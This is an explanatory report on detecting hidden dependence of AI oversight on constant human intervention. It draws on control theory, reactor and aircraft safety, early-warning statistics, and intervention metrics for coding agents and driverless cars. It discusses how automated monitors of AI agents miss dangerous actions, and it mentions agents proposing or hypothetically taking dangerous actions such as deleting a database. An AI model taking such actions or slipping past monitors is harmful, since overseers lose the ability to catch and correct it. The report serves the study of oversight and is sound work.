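# AI oversight that depends on constant human intervention: how to detect it, measure it and test it

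## Why a clean record does not show that oversight is robust

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written scan report is doing this, as is a programmer who reads each command that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) proposes to execute. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. An oversight regime consists of the people who oversee a system and the automated checks, rules and procedures that help them.

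A clean record, with few accidents and complaints, is the usual evidence that an oversight regime works, but it can have two causes. The AI system may rarely do anything dangerous, or it may do dangerous things constantly while people catch and correct them. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart until the people doing this work are overloaded, tired or absent.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervening, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Measuring that reduction requires a comparison with what would have happened without the oversight, but a record of harm covers only what did happen. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses narrower terms, with "control" meaning measures that prevent failures before or during operation and "oversight"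 meaning governance and review after the fact. Most regimes in use combine the two, so the wider definition of oversight is more useful for asking what a record depends on.

### Four kinds of intervention

An intervention is any act by a person that changes what the AI system, or an automated check on it, would otherwise have done. It helps to sort interventions because some are easy to count while others leave almost no trace.

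The most visible interventions are decisions on single cases, such as refusing a command, correcting an output or halting a process. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, by default asks its user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Only the refusals are interventions, but users had to answer the other prompts too. Users can also let the agent run and interrupt it when they dislike what it is doing. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users interrupt about 5% of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9%.

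Some interventions begin when the AI system asks for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than its users interrupt it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, is to offer a choice between approaches. In another 12%, it lacks a password, token or access right that it needs to continue. Similarly, when a driverless car cannot proceed, or its software has low confidence in how to proceed, a remote worker looks at the scene and sends guidance, usually without controlling the steering or brakes.

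People also have to maintain the monitor, an automated check, often itself an AI model, that reads an AI system's actions and blocks or flags some of them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used repeated runs to find cases where its monitor behaved inconsistently, then tightened the monitor until it behaved consistently. This work isn't tied to any particular action, so a count of refusals and interruptions will miss it.

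Unrecorded workarounds are the hardest to see. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined logging in 4,550 sets of code changes that AI agents had submitted to 81 open-source projects. Logging is code that makes a program record what it is doing so that engineers can diagnose faults later. Humans made 72.5% of the later repairs to the agents' logging, mostly by fixing the code themselves without asking for a change during review. A manager who read only the review comments would conclude that the agents' logging was fine. The study found these repairs in the version history, but nobody had recorded them as corrections of an AI system. The study covers only logging in popular projects, and the proportion may be quite different elsewhere.

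Some workarounds sit outside official systems. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's account from a university where a chatbot was supposed to answer staff questions about a training fund. The transaction log was too big for the model to read, so one employee wrote a script that condensed it into summaries. The chatbot then worked, but it relied on a private script that no official process governed. This is a single first-person account and shows only that such things happen. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) summarises fieldwork by Fox and colleagues at two sites of waste labour. They call this sort of effort patchwork, in which people fill the gap between what an AI system supposedly does and what it does, and their temporary fixes become permanent.

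### Stability with and without correction

Nuclear engineers draw a similar distinction. In *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a component passive if it needs no external input to operate, and active otherwise. A passive component works through natural laws, the properties of its materials or energy stored inside it.

In oversight, passive stability means that a system returns to a safe state after a disturbance without anyone acting. Active stability lasts only while someone or something keeps correcting the system. Claude Code can show either, depending on its settings. With the default prompts, a command does not run until someone approves it, so the agent waits if the user walks away. With automatic approval, which experienced users switch on in more than 40% of sessions, the agent carries on, and the user is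 protected largely by being there to interrupt it. An automated monitor that blocks dangerous commands also provides active stability, because it takes over the correcting from the person but has to keep doing it.

The IAEA warns that passive devices can still break or be sabotaged, and that "fail-safe" is meaningful only for a stated kind of failure. The approval prompt, for example, fails safe when the user is absent, but not when the user clicks "approve" without reading.

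Three more terms describe a regime in numbers. Its intervention load is the amount of human work it needs to keep its record, counted per action, per hour or per unit of output. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, gives formulas for interventions per task and per step. Its catch rate is the share of dangerous or wrong actions that oversight stops before they do harm. Its grace period is the time, in hours or days, between the end of intervention and the first serious failure. "Grace period" also comes from reactor safety, where the IAEA defines it as the time after an accident during which a safety function holds without staff action. The agency preferred it to "walkaway safe", which might suggest that the staff can leave.

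### Two regimes with the same record

The problem with judging by outcomes fits in one line:

harm seen = dangerous events × (1 − catch rate)

Someone who counts only harms can't tell how many dangerous events the AI system produced or what fraction of them the overseers caught. Suppose that under regime A the system produces one dangerous event a month and the overseers catch none, while under regime B it produces 100 and they catch 99. Both regimes have one harm a month. If the catch rate then halves, say because half the staff are ill, regime A still has one harm a month because its overseers were already catching nothing. Regime B goes from one harm a month to 50.5, because its overseers now catch only 49.5% of the 100 events.

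| Regime | Dangerous events a month | Catch rate | Harms a month | Harms if the catch rate halves | Harms if catching stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 99% | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |

B is also vulnerable to much smaller lapses in oversight. If its overseers miss two events in a hundred instead of one, the harm doubles.

Even ten years of harm data would not help an analyst tell A from B if dangerous events arrive independently at a steady average rate, each has the same chance of slipping past the overseers, and B's overseers keep up their work throughout. The harms under A and B would then follow the same statistical pattern, with about a 37% chance of a month without harm under each. Real records have further weaknesses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots, points out that an absence of recorded harm may come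 from limited use, conservative operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

The same framework recommends logging near misses and human corrections along with accidents. These logs would distinguish the example regimes within a month, since B's would hold 99 catches and A's none. In practice, catches are harder to count and the count is harder to interpret. Anthropic tested the monitor behind Claude Code's "auto mode" on 52 real dangerous actions by its agent. Anthropic reports that the monitor, which then ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 17% of them. But all 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the 17% miss rate applies only to dangers that people can recognise.

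Interventions do not always improve the outcome. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) estimates their causal effects by introducing them at random into the runs of AI agents. The effects varied substantially with the action and the agent's state. Some interventions do harm. US investigators found that a driverless Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The one-line formula leaves out such harm. It also treats the number of dangerous events as fixed, but a blocked agent may try another route, which may also be dangerous.

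A change in the intervention rate is easier to interpret alongside a measure of results. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the combination of intervention rate and success rate as a benchmark for safe autonomy in robots. Anthropic has published both measures for its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions alone could have meant that Claude Code made fewer mistakes or that staff checked its work less. The higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely, although an agent can finish a task and still do harm along the way.

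### Declared and hidden dependence

Regime B can be acceptable. An airliner would soon be in trouble without a pilot, but everyone concerned knows this, and airlines train, roster and rest their crews accordingly. This is declared dependence. Dependence is hidden when the people who rely on a regime do not know that it needs certain human work, or how much.

The best-documented case of hidden human intervention comes from fast food. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-throughs, and it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking and achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, those rates counted only intervention by restaurant staff. Off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, entered every order in the first version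 of Presto's own technology, which the company deployed from September 2022, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that it began to pilot in June 2023. Several executives knew about the workers' role and worried about it internally. One had written in January 2022 that with humans in the loop "accuracy is not a major concern". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

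Presto's workers were doing the job itself, not guarding against danger, so this is not strictly a case of safety oversight. But it shows how much depends on where someone draws the boundary of a system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line whose products go to human quality inspectors. Management can describe it as an automated line plus a separate inspection, or as one system that includes the inspectors. The defect rate of the line alone may be very different from that of the line with its inspectors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) warns against confusing an AI agent's accuracy with the reliability of the whole arrangement of people and machines, because tests of the agent in isolation overlook what they achieve together. Presto made the opposite mistake and credited the software with the combined result.

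A company can also disclose that its system depends on human help without disclosing how much. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run autonomous vehicles in the United States how often remote workers assist their cars. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that all seven acknowledged using such workers but refused to give the frequency. Outsiders therefore know that the cars need human help, but not whether they need it once a week or several times an hour. A low frequency would be consistent with the companies' assurances that the cars can drive safely without remote help. The companies may have commercial reasons for withholding the figure, so their refusal is not evidence that it is high, but without it their safety records cannot show how much the cars depend on remote workers.

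Some dependence on human intervention is unavoidable. Even a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which an agent can do little damage, needs someone to configure it for each new capability, and Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance". Engineers have to test the passive parts of a reactor because they corrode. Constant adjustment is normal in well-run operations of every sort, so we learn little about an oversight regime from the fact that it needs people. The useful questions are how much work it needs, who does that work, and what happens when they stop.

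Three things are most of what a clean record leaves out. The first is the intervention load, which is all the work people do to catch problems, including the part nobody has written down. The second is the grace period, which is how long the record would stay clean if that work stopped. On average, the first harm would come after about seven hours under regime B and after a month under regime A. The third is what happens when the grace period runs out. Several of the driverless-car companies say that a car that loses contact with its remote worker will typically pull over and wait. If it can reach the roadside unaided, which the senator's office does not take for granted, the result is a stationary car and a delayed passenger. Regime B has no equivalent way to stop, so its harms would continue at 100 a month until someone resumed the work.

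## How a system held in place by correction behaves

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep machines near a chosen state, has a simple model of active stability. The model gives a formula for the grace period and shows how a regime can come to depend more on its overseers while its record of outcomes stays the same.

### The correction model

Suppose a coding agent maintains a large program, and let x be the number of faults above or below the usual level. Faults breed, because the agent copies faulty code and builds new features on top of it. If nobody intervenes, the deviation x grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate a per day. Overseers find and repair faults, which shrinks the deviation at a rate k per day. Random shocks of strength σ, such as unusually hard or easy tasks, push x up and down. The change in x over a short time dt is

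dx = (a − k)x dt + σ dW

where dW is a random number with mean zero and variance dt.

If k is larger than a, deviations die away at the net recovery rate, k − a. At a net rate of 1 a day, a deviation shrinks to 37% of its size in a day. New shocks keep arriving, so x never settles at zero but fluctuates around it. The shocks add σ² to the variance of x each day, while recovery removes 2(k − a) times the variance. These balance when

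variance = σ²/(2(k − a))

Now suppose that correction stops, so that k drops to zero, at a moment when the deviation is x₀. Ignoring further shocks, x grows exponentially and reaches a safety limit L after a time

T = (1/a) ln(L/x₀)

This is the grace period. The correction rate k does not appear in it, so faster correction before the stop lengthens it only by making x₀ smaller.

In a passively stable system, a is below zero and the formula for T does not apply, because x never reaches the limit without new shocks. Other systems drift at a constant speed v regardless of their deviation, for example when an agent adds the same number of unrelated faults every day. Their grace period is (L − x₀)/v.

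How much time a wider safety margin adds depends on the kind of drift. Under constant drift, doubling a distant limit roughly doubles the grace period. Under proportional growth, doubling the limit adds only (ln 2)/a, which is 3.5 days if a is 0.2 and 21 hours if a is 0.8.

### The same record with a shorter grace period

Let σ² be 2, L be 10 and x₀ be 1. At first a is 0.2 a day and the staff correct at a rate k of 1.2. Over the next year the agent takes on harder work and a rises to 0.8. The staff respond by finding and repairing faults faster, which raises k to 1.8. The table compares these two situations with one in which a rises but the staff do not speed up, and one in which the system is passively stable. The typical correction is k times the standard deviation of x.

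| Situation | a | k | Variance of x | Typical correction per day | Grace period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 11.5 days |
| A year later, faster staff | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 days |
| A year later, staff no faster | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 days |
| Passively stable | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | No fixed limit |

With the faster staff, the net recovery rate is 1 both before and after the change, so the variance stays at 1. The safety limit is ten standard deviations away in both cases, and a manager who looks only at outcomes sees no change. But the typical correction has risen by half and the grace period has fallen by three-quarters. A three-day weekend without overseers would usually have been harmless at the start of the year, but by the end it would probably cause a serious failure.

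The formula for T gives a somewhat too long time because it leaves out the shocks that continue after the overseers leave. If we include them, the typical (root-mean-square) deviation reaches the limit after 7.2 days at first and 2.4 days a year later. The passively stable system receives the same shocks, but without correction its variance rises from 1 to 5 and stays there, and random shocks would take decades on average to carry it to the limit. While the staff are at work, its outcomes look exactly like those of the system that would fail within three days.

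### The least information that correction needs

An overseer who doesn't know which way a system has moved cannot push it back. The data-rate theorem turns this into a number. Take a linear system that moves in discrete steps, and split its motion into modes, which are independent directions of movement. If nobody corrects it, the deviation in each mode multiplies by some factor λ at every step, and the mode is unstable if the size of λ is 1 or more. To hold the system, information must reach the controller at a rate of R bits per step, where

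R > sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable modes

A mode that doubles at each step needs more than one bit per step, and one that quadruples needs more than two. Stable modes add nothing to the sum.

According to Kostina and Hassibi's *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), Tatikonda and Mitter extended the result from a single mode to many, for systems with bounded noise. Nair and Evans proved that the same condition is necessary and sufficient to keep the mean-square deviation finite when shocks can be arbitrarily large. Nair, Evans and colleagues explain the condition in terms of volume in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*. At each step, the volume of the region where the system might be is multiplied by the product of the unstable factors. A message of R bits can tell the controller which of 2^R parts of that region the system is in. If the region grows faster than the messages can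 divide it, uncertainty about the system's position increases without limit. Nair and colleagues also extended the theorem to nonlinear systems close to their target state.

In the worked example, λ is e^a per day, so the minimum is 1.44a bits a day. It rises from 0.29 to 1.15 bits a day while the outcome record stays flat. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) points out that the strength of the shocks does not affect this minimum. Shock strength does affect how much information a given standard of performance requires.

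The minimum number of bits per step only stops the deviation from growing forever. Kostina and Hassibi give the number of extra bits needed to keep it small. For a single mode with Gaussian shocks, keeping the mean-square deviation within twice the smallest achievable value takes half a bit per step above the minimum. Keeping it within 10% of that value takes 1.7 bits per step above the minimum.

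These quantities are small, but so is the information in many acts of oversight. An approval or refusal carries at most one bit. If users approve 93% of prompts, as Claude Code's users do, and each answer is independent of the last, an answer carries 0.37 bits on average. A written explanation of what went wrong carries far more. These figures can't serve as an engineering specification for AI oversight, since that would require knowing λ. They do show that oversight requires a minimum amount of information, however skilled the overseer is.

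Information can also be lost earlier, during measurement. The classical theorem assumes a perfect measurement sent through a channel with limited capacity. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that when measurements are noisy or distorted, they must still carry information about the unstable modes at no less than the same minimum rate, whatever estimator or controller is used. Even many attentive overseers of an AI system may fail if the logs they read leave out too much.

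### Aircraft that cannot fly without correction

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture by Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, describes machines that depend on correction and what went wrong with some of them. His simplest case is a person balancing a stick on one hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so someone whose eyes and muscles can follow movements up to about two cycles a second can balance a long stick easily but has great trouble with one much shorter than a foot and a half.

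Practice does not remove the difficulty, because feedback obeys a kind of conservation law. Engineers call the factor by which feedback shrinks or amplifies a disturbance its sensitivity. A value below 1 is an improvement on leaving the system alone, and a value above 1 makes matters worse. Hendrik Bode's integrals fix the total of the logarithm of sensitivity over all frequencies. For a stable system the total is zero, so every improvement at one frequency costs an equal deterioration at another. For an unstable system it is

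∫ ln|sensitivity| dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates)

which is positive, so the deterioration always outweighs the improvement. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. Real hardware makes this worse, because it responds accurately only up to some frequency, and the designer has to pile all the dirt below it.

The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, came close to this limit. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds for efficiency, which made it much more unstable at lower speeds. At worst, a deviation in pitch grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in about 0.12 seconds. Accurate control was impossible above about 40 radians a second because the airframe bent and the computers sampled too slowly. Stein calculated from the growth rate and this frequency limit that any controller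 with the required performance would amplify some disturbances by at least 75%. The best achievable phase margin, a measure of how much extra delay the control loop can tolerate, was about 35 degrees, below the military standard of 45.

Several design teams worked on the controls with advanced software before they all accepted that the limit was real. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the standard for it. It then completed 374 test flights without incident, so a system can depend totally on correction and still be safe for years. To be that safe, the aircraft needed three digital control channels and three analogue backups, because, in Stein's words, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die."

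His rule of thumb is that the controller should be able to respond at frequencies at least ten times the growth rate. Applied loosely to the worked example, the rule means overseers should respond within about half a day when a is 0.2 and within three hours when it is 0.8. A team that reviews the agent's work each morning would be too slow in both cases, and much too slow in the second.

Stein also stresses that correction with limited power can rescue a system only from limited deviations. In the example, suppose the staff can remove at most six faults a day. A deviation of x adds ax faults a day, so the staff can no longer catch up once x exceeds 6/a. As a rises from 0.2 to 0.8, this threshold falls from 30, well outside the safety limit of 10, to 7.5, which is inside it. Ordinary fluctuations almost never reach 7.5, so the change is invisible in daily records, but one large shock could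 now start a failure that the full team cannot stop.

Something like this destroyed a prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter in February 1989. The aircraft was about half as unstable as the X-29, and investigators traced the crash to oscillations in which the control surfaces reached their limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993, and it took another redesign to fix the problem.

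### Slowing down before a tipping point

If dependence on correction grows gradually, we might hope to see some sign of it before the system fails. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions sends a system into a very different state. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence that systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the climate may show the same warning signs as they approach a tipping point.

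The best-known sign that a system is nearing a threshold is critical slowing down. The forces that return the system to its normal state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. New shocks then arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, and the variance of the system's state rises. Autocorrelation also rises, meaning that the system's state today better predicts its state tomorrow.

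The correction model reproduces all of this if the staff keep k at 1.2 while a increases. When a is 0.2, the variance is 1 and the correlation between one day's deviation and the next day's is 0.37. The variance and correlation rise to 2.5 and 0.67 when a is 0.8, and to 10 and 0.90 when a is 1.1. When a reaches 1.2, the system no longer recovers.

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, confirmed the effect in yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their own walls, which feeds their neighbours, so sparse populations grow poorly. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population, such as 1 cell in 750, into fresh sugar solution. Heavier dilution works like a higher death rate. They repeated this at eight levels of dilution and mapped the point beyond which every population collapses.

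They then followed at least 46 identical populations at each dilution level for five days. The standard deviation of population density began to rise well before the tipping point and more than doubled as dilution approached it. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long a fluctuation persists, rose from under two days to more than a week. Populations at higher dilution were also more fragile, and died out after a day in salty water that those at low dilution recovered from.

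*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports similar evidence from a field experiment. Researchers added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

### False alarms and missed collapses

In both experiments the researchers knew that a collapse was coming and had something to compare it with. A manager usually has one system with one history, and doesn't know whether a collapse is coming. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how well the signs work under those conditions. They used records of a simulated population and a laboratory population of water fleas, and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system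 and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then generated 500 artificial histories from each model and checked how often a rising trend in variance distinguished the two kinds of history.

Rising variance was a poor warning sign. With the alarm set to go off falsely in 5% of stable histories, it detected 25% of the approaching collapses in the simulated case, 5% in the water-flea case and 5.4% in the glaciation case. The last two figures are about what random guessing would give. To catch 90% of collapses, a manager would have to accept false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of stable histories, respectively. A method that compared how well the two models fitted each history did better, detecting 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses at the 5% false-alarm rate. The glaciation record, where it detected every collapse, had 121 data points, compared with 40 and 16 for the others. All of these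 are favourable cases, since the artificial histories obeyed the assumptions behind the warning signs.

Warning signs seem more reliable in hindsight than they are. Some stable systems collapse by chance, and *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that the same rising patterns can appear before these collapses as before real tipping points. An analyst who studies only histories that ended in collapse will therefore find warnings in systems that were never deteriorating. Reviews of AI incidents are open to the same mistake because they begin with an incident.

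Results from field data have been discouraging too. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from nine lakes. Few of the abrupt changes in those records met the criteria for a critical transition, and most warning indicators predicted change no better than chance. Indicators that combined several measurements did slightly better than those based on one.

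*Early warning signals* (2013) argues that an indicator with many false alarms may be acceptable if missing a collapse is much worse than investigating needlessly. For AI oversight, that supports using a rise in variance as a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't support treating the absence of a rise as reassurance.

### How compensation hides the warning

Even a perfect statistical method could not detect the change from the outcomes in the worked example, because their variance and autocorrelation both depend on k − a, which the staff have kept at 1. A longer record would not help, just as it would not help to tell regime A from regime B. The change is visible in the staff's effort, which has risen by half.

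Effort alone can be misleading, however. Suppose a stays at 0.2 but the shocks become stronger, with σ² rising from 2 to 3.2, and the staff again raise k to 1.8. The variance is still 1 and the typical correction is still 1.8, but the grace period by the formula remains 11.5 days. The two cases differ in how fast deviations disappear. The net recovery rate is 1.6 a day with stronger shocks and 1 a day with faster growth. An analyst with records of both deviations and corrections can estimate k from the size of the corrections and the net rate from how long deviations last, then subtract the net rate from k to get a.

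Financial markets may be a real case in which variance rises for a reason other than weak recovery. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability rose before market crashes without the slowing expected before a tipping point.

Staff cannot compensate forever. Suppose a climbs by 0.1 a month from 0.2, and the staff cannot raise k above 2. They match every increase for eight months, which keeps the variance at 1, and then reach their limit. Five months later the variance has doubled, and five months after that the system no longer recovers. The outcome record starts to show the problem only when the staff have no more correction to add, and by then the grace period is down to 2.3 days. If they had never compensated, the variance would have started to rise in the first month, when the grace period was still about 11 days.

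Researchers who study how organisations cope with surprise call this pattern decompensation. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat define it as a system exhausting its capacity to adapt as challenges cascade. Performance holds up while the reserves run down, then drops quickly. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) adds that when people fill the gaps, others can easily overlook the need for reserves. Under pressure to produce more, an organisation may then cut the resources that were keeping it going.

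In the example, if a manager halves the correction rate at the start of the year, k falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the variance rises to 2.5. If the manager makes the same cut at the end of the year, k falls from 1.8 to 0.9, barely above a, and the variance rises to 10. The manager could not predict this difference from the outcome record.

Stein's simplified account of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 shows decompensation over a single night. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Operating rules forbade running it for long below 700 megawatts of heat. After an operator forgot to switch on the automatic power hold, output fell to 30 megawatts, and the crew raised it only to 200. Excess water then weakened the reaction. Control rods were withdrawn to compensate, until only six to eight remained in the core, although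 the rules required at least 30.

The reactor's power held steady at 200 megawatts while this went on, so anyone watching only the power would have thought the reactor was under control. The crew had also disabled circuits that would have shut it down automatically. When steam began to build up again, the controls drove in the available rods at full speed, but they were too weak and too slow. Stein thinks the automatic shutdown could still have saved the plant quite late in the sequence.

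### Where the model is too simple

A single number x cannot describe an AI system. An agent's code may become less reliable while the agent also collects access rights it does not need and spends more money. Each of these problems grows at its own rate and can make the others worse. Overseers tend to correct what they measure, so a regime can look steady in every recorded dimension while an unrecorded problem grows. For systems with many interacting parts, Suweis and D'Odorico (2014), in *Early Warning Signs in Social-Ecological Networks*, propose using the largest entry in the table of the parts' variances and covariances as a warning indicator. That helps only if someone has measured the right parts. Li and colleagues' result also applies here, because no controller can stabilize an unstable mode if the observations carry too little information about it.

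People also correct at intervals, not continuously as in the model, and the deviation grows unchecked between reviews. If nobody looks at the agent's work for two days, the deviation multiplies by 1.5 when a is 0.2 and by 5 when a is 0.8. The next review must remove a third of the deviation in the first case and four-fifths in the second just to return it to its earlier level. If requests for help wait in a queue, the gaps between reviews grow longer when the staff are busiest.

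Some failures do not grow. An agent that deletes a customer database does all the damage in one act, and there may be no earlier fluctuation to warn of it. The one-line formula used for regimes A and B is the better model for a stream of unrelated dangerous acts. The correction model fits best where uncaught errors produce more errors, as with faulty code that an agent later copies.

Even there, a is hard to estimate. Calculating it from k and the net recovery rate requires a log of corrections as well as outcomes. Any repairs missing from the log will make k, and therefore a, look too low, so the grace period will look longer than it is. A more direct method is to stop correcting for a short, planned period and measure how fast the deviation grows.

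## Measuring how much intervention a regime needs

A log of corrections is useful only if someone decides what counts as a correction and what to divide the total by. Software companies, robotics researchers and regulators have made those choices differently, and each measure leaves something out.

### Interventions per thousand actions

The simplest measure of intervention load is a rate:

interventions per thousand actions = 1,000 × interventions ÷ actions

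Claude Code's users refuse 7% of approval prompts, or 70 per thousand. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. That is at least 100 interventions per thousand steps for those systems.

The intervention rate depends heavily on the unit used to count it. An agent that splits the same job into twice as many commands halves its interventions per command without becoming any safer. Counting per turn, where a turn is everything the agent does before it next stops, has the opposite problem because the rate rises as turns get longer. If users interrupt at a constant rate per minute, doubling the length of a turn roughly doubles the chance that they interrupt it. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile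 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

A count also doesn't distinguish between reasons for intervening. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Only some of these interruptions suggest that the agent was making a mistake.

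A count of interventions also doesn't show whether they worked. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 34 of the runs, some part of the system responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the underlying error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back. These responses were automated, and a sample of failed runs will contain few successful repairs. Still, a human overseer who corrects only symptoms could likewise log ten interventions for a single fault.

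### Human minutes per hour of operation

Counting time instead of events gives an hour-long repair more weight than a ten-second approval:

human minutes per hour = minutes people spend on oversight ÷ hours the AI system runs

The total should include reading and watching that lead to no intervention, as well as upkeep, such as the time Cursor's engineers spent tightening their monitor.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published enough data to set an upper limit on part of this figure. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which provides over 400,000 rides and drives over four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride. If every car were on the road all the time, the limit would be 1.4 minutes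 per car per hour. But the fleet averages only about eight miles an hour per car over the whole week, so the cars are probably parked for much of it, and the limit per hour of driving is higher, perhaps double.

Waymo's staff must spend less time helping cars than the ceiling, because they answer requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. The calculation does not show how often they help. An average of 1.8 minutes per ride could mean several ten-second answers on every ride, or one 18-minute session every ten rides. The calculation also excludes everyone outside remote assistance, such as engineers who fix the software afterwards.

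An average intervention rate also doesn't show peaks in demand. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its staff could respond.

### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

Robotics researchers came at the same question from the other side and asked how long an operator can look away. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), define neglect tolerance as the time it takes for a robot's effectiveness to fall below an acceptable minimum once its user stops attending to it. Combined with the time each interaction takes, it gives the fraction of a person's attention that one robot demands:

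attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once. It is the inverse of attention demand:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works acceptably for 20 minutes on its own, and an engineer then needs five minutes to read what it has done and give it new instructions. The agent takes up five minutes in every 25, or 20% of the engineer's attention. While it works for 20 minutes, the engineer has time to deal with four other agents, so the fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5.

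Five agents is an upper limit in this example, since the engineer would have no free minutes left. Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of agents, because the engineer has to work out which one needs attention and remember what it was doing. If this adds two minutes to each interaction, fan-out drops to 3.9. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the standard formula for assuming ideal conditions and ignoring false alarms, which also reduce fan-out. If each agent raises one needless request per cycle and the engineer spends three minutes on it, the attention each agent takes per cycle rises from five minutes to eight, and fan-out falls from 5 to 3.5.

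One way to measure neglect time is to put a robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it keeps making progress. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tried this with simulated robots and found that it consistently overestimated how long people would really leave a robot alone. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot before it got stuck. They also distrusted its ability to solve small problems, so they gave it shorter tasks than it could handle.

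Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. A robot can be active without being neglected. For example, a moving car is active nearly all the time, but one person cannot drive two at once. Olsen and Wood also concluded that they could not measure interaction time directly, because most of it is thinking. Instead they gave users more robots than the users could manage, took the average number of active robots as the fan-out, and divided activity time by it to estimate the effort of each interaction. A company could do the same with coding agents by giving engineers more than they can manage and counting how many are doing useful work.

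These measures have other limitations. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more capable. Olsen and Goodrich also count reprogramming between runs as interaction, and point out that engineers may spend tremendous effort on it even when the robot appears autonomous.

The most important omission for safety is what happens after the neglect time runs out. The robot in their example stops at an obstacle and waits. A coding agent with a neglect tolerance of 20 minutes might also pause after that time, or it might delete a database.

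### The share of cases that need review

Many regimes check finished work rather than single actions. Their natural measure is the share of cases that people must review to reach a fixed level of reliability. This share can differ a lot between systems with similar unaided accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but which needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% reliability.

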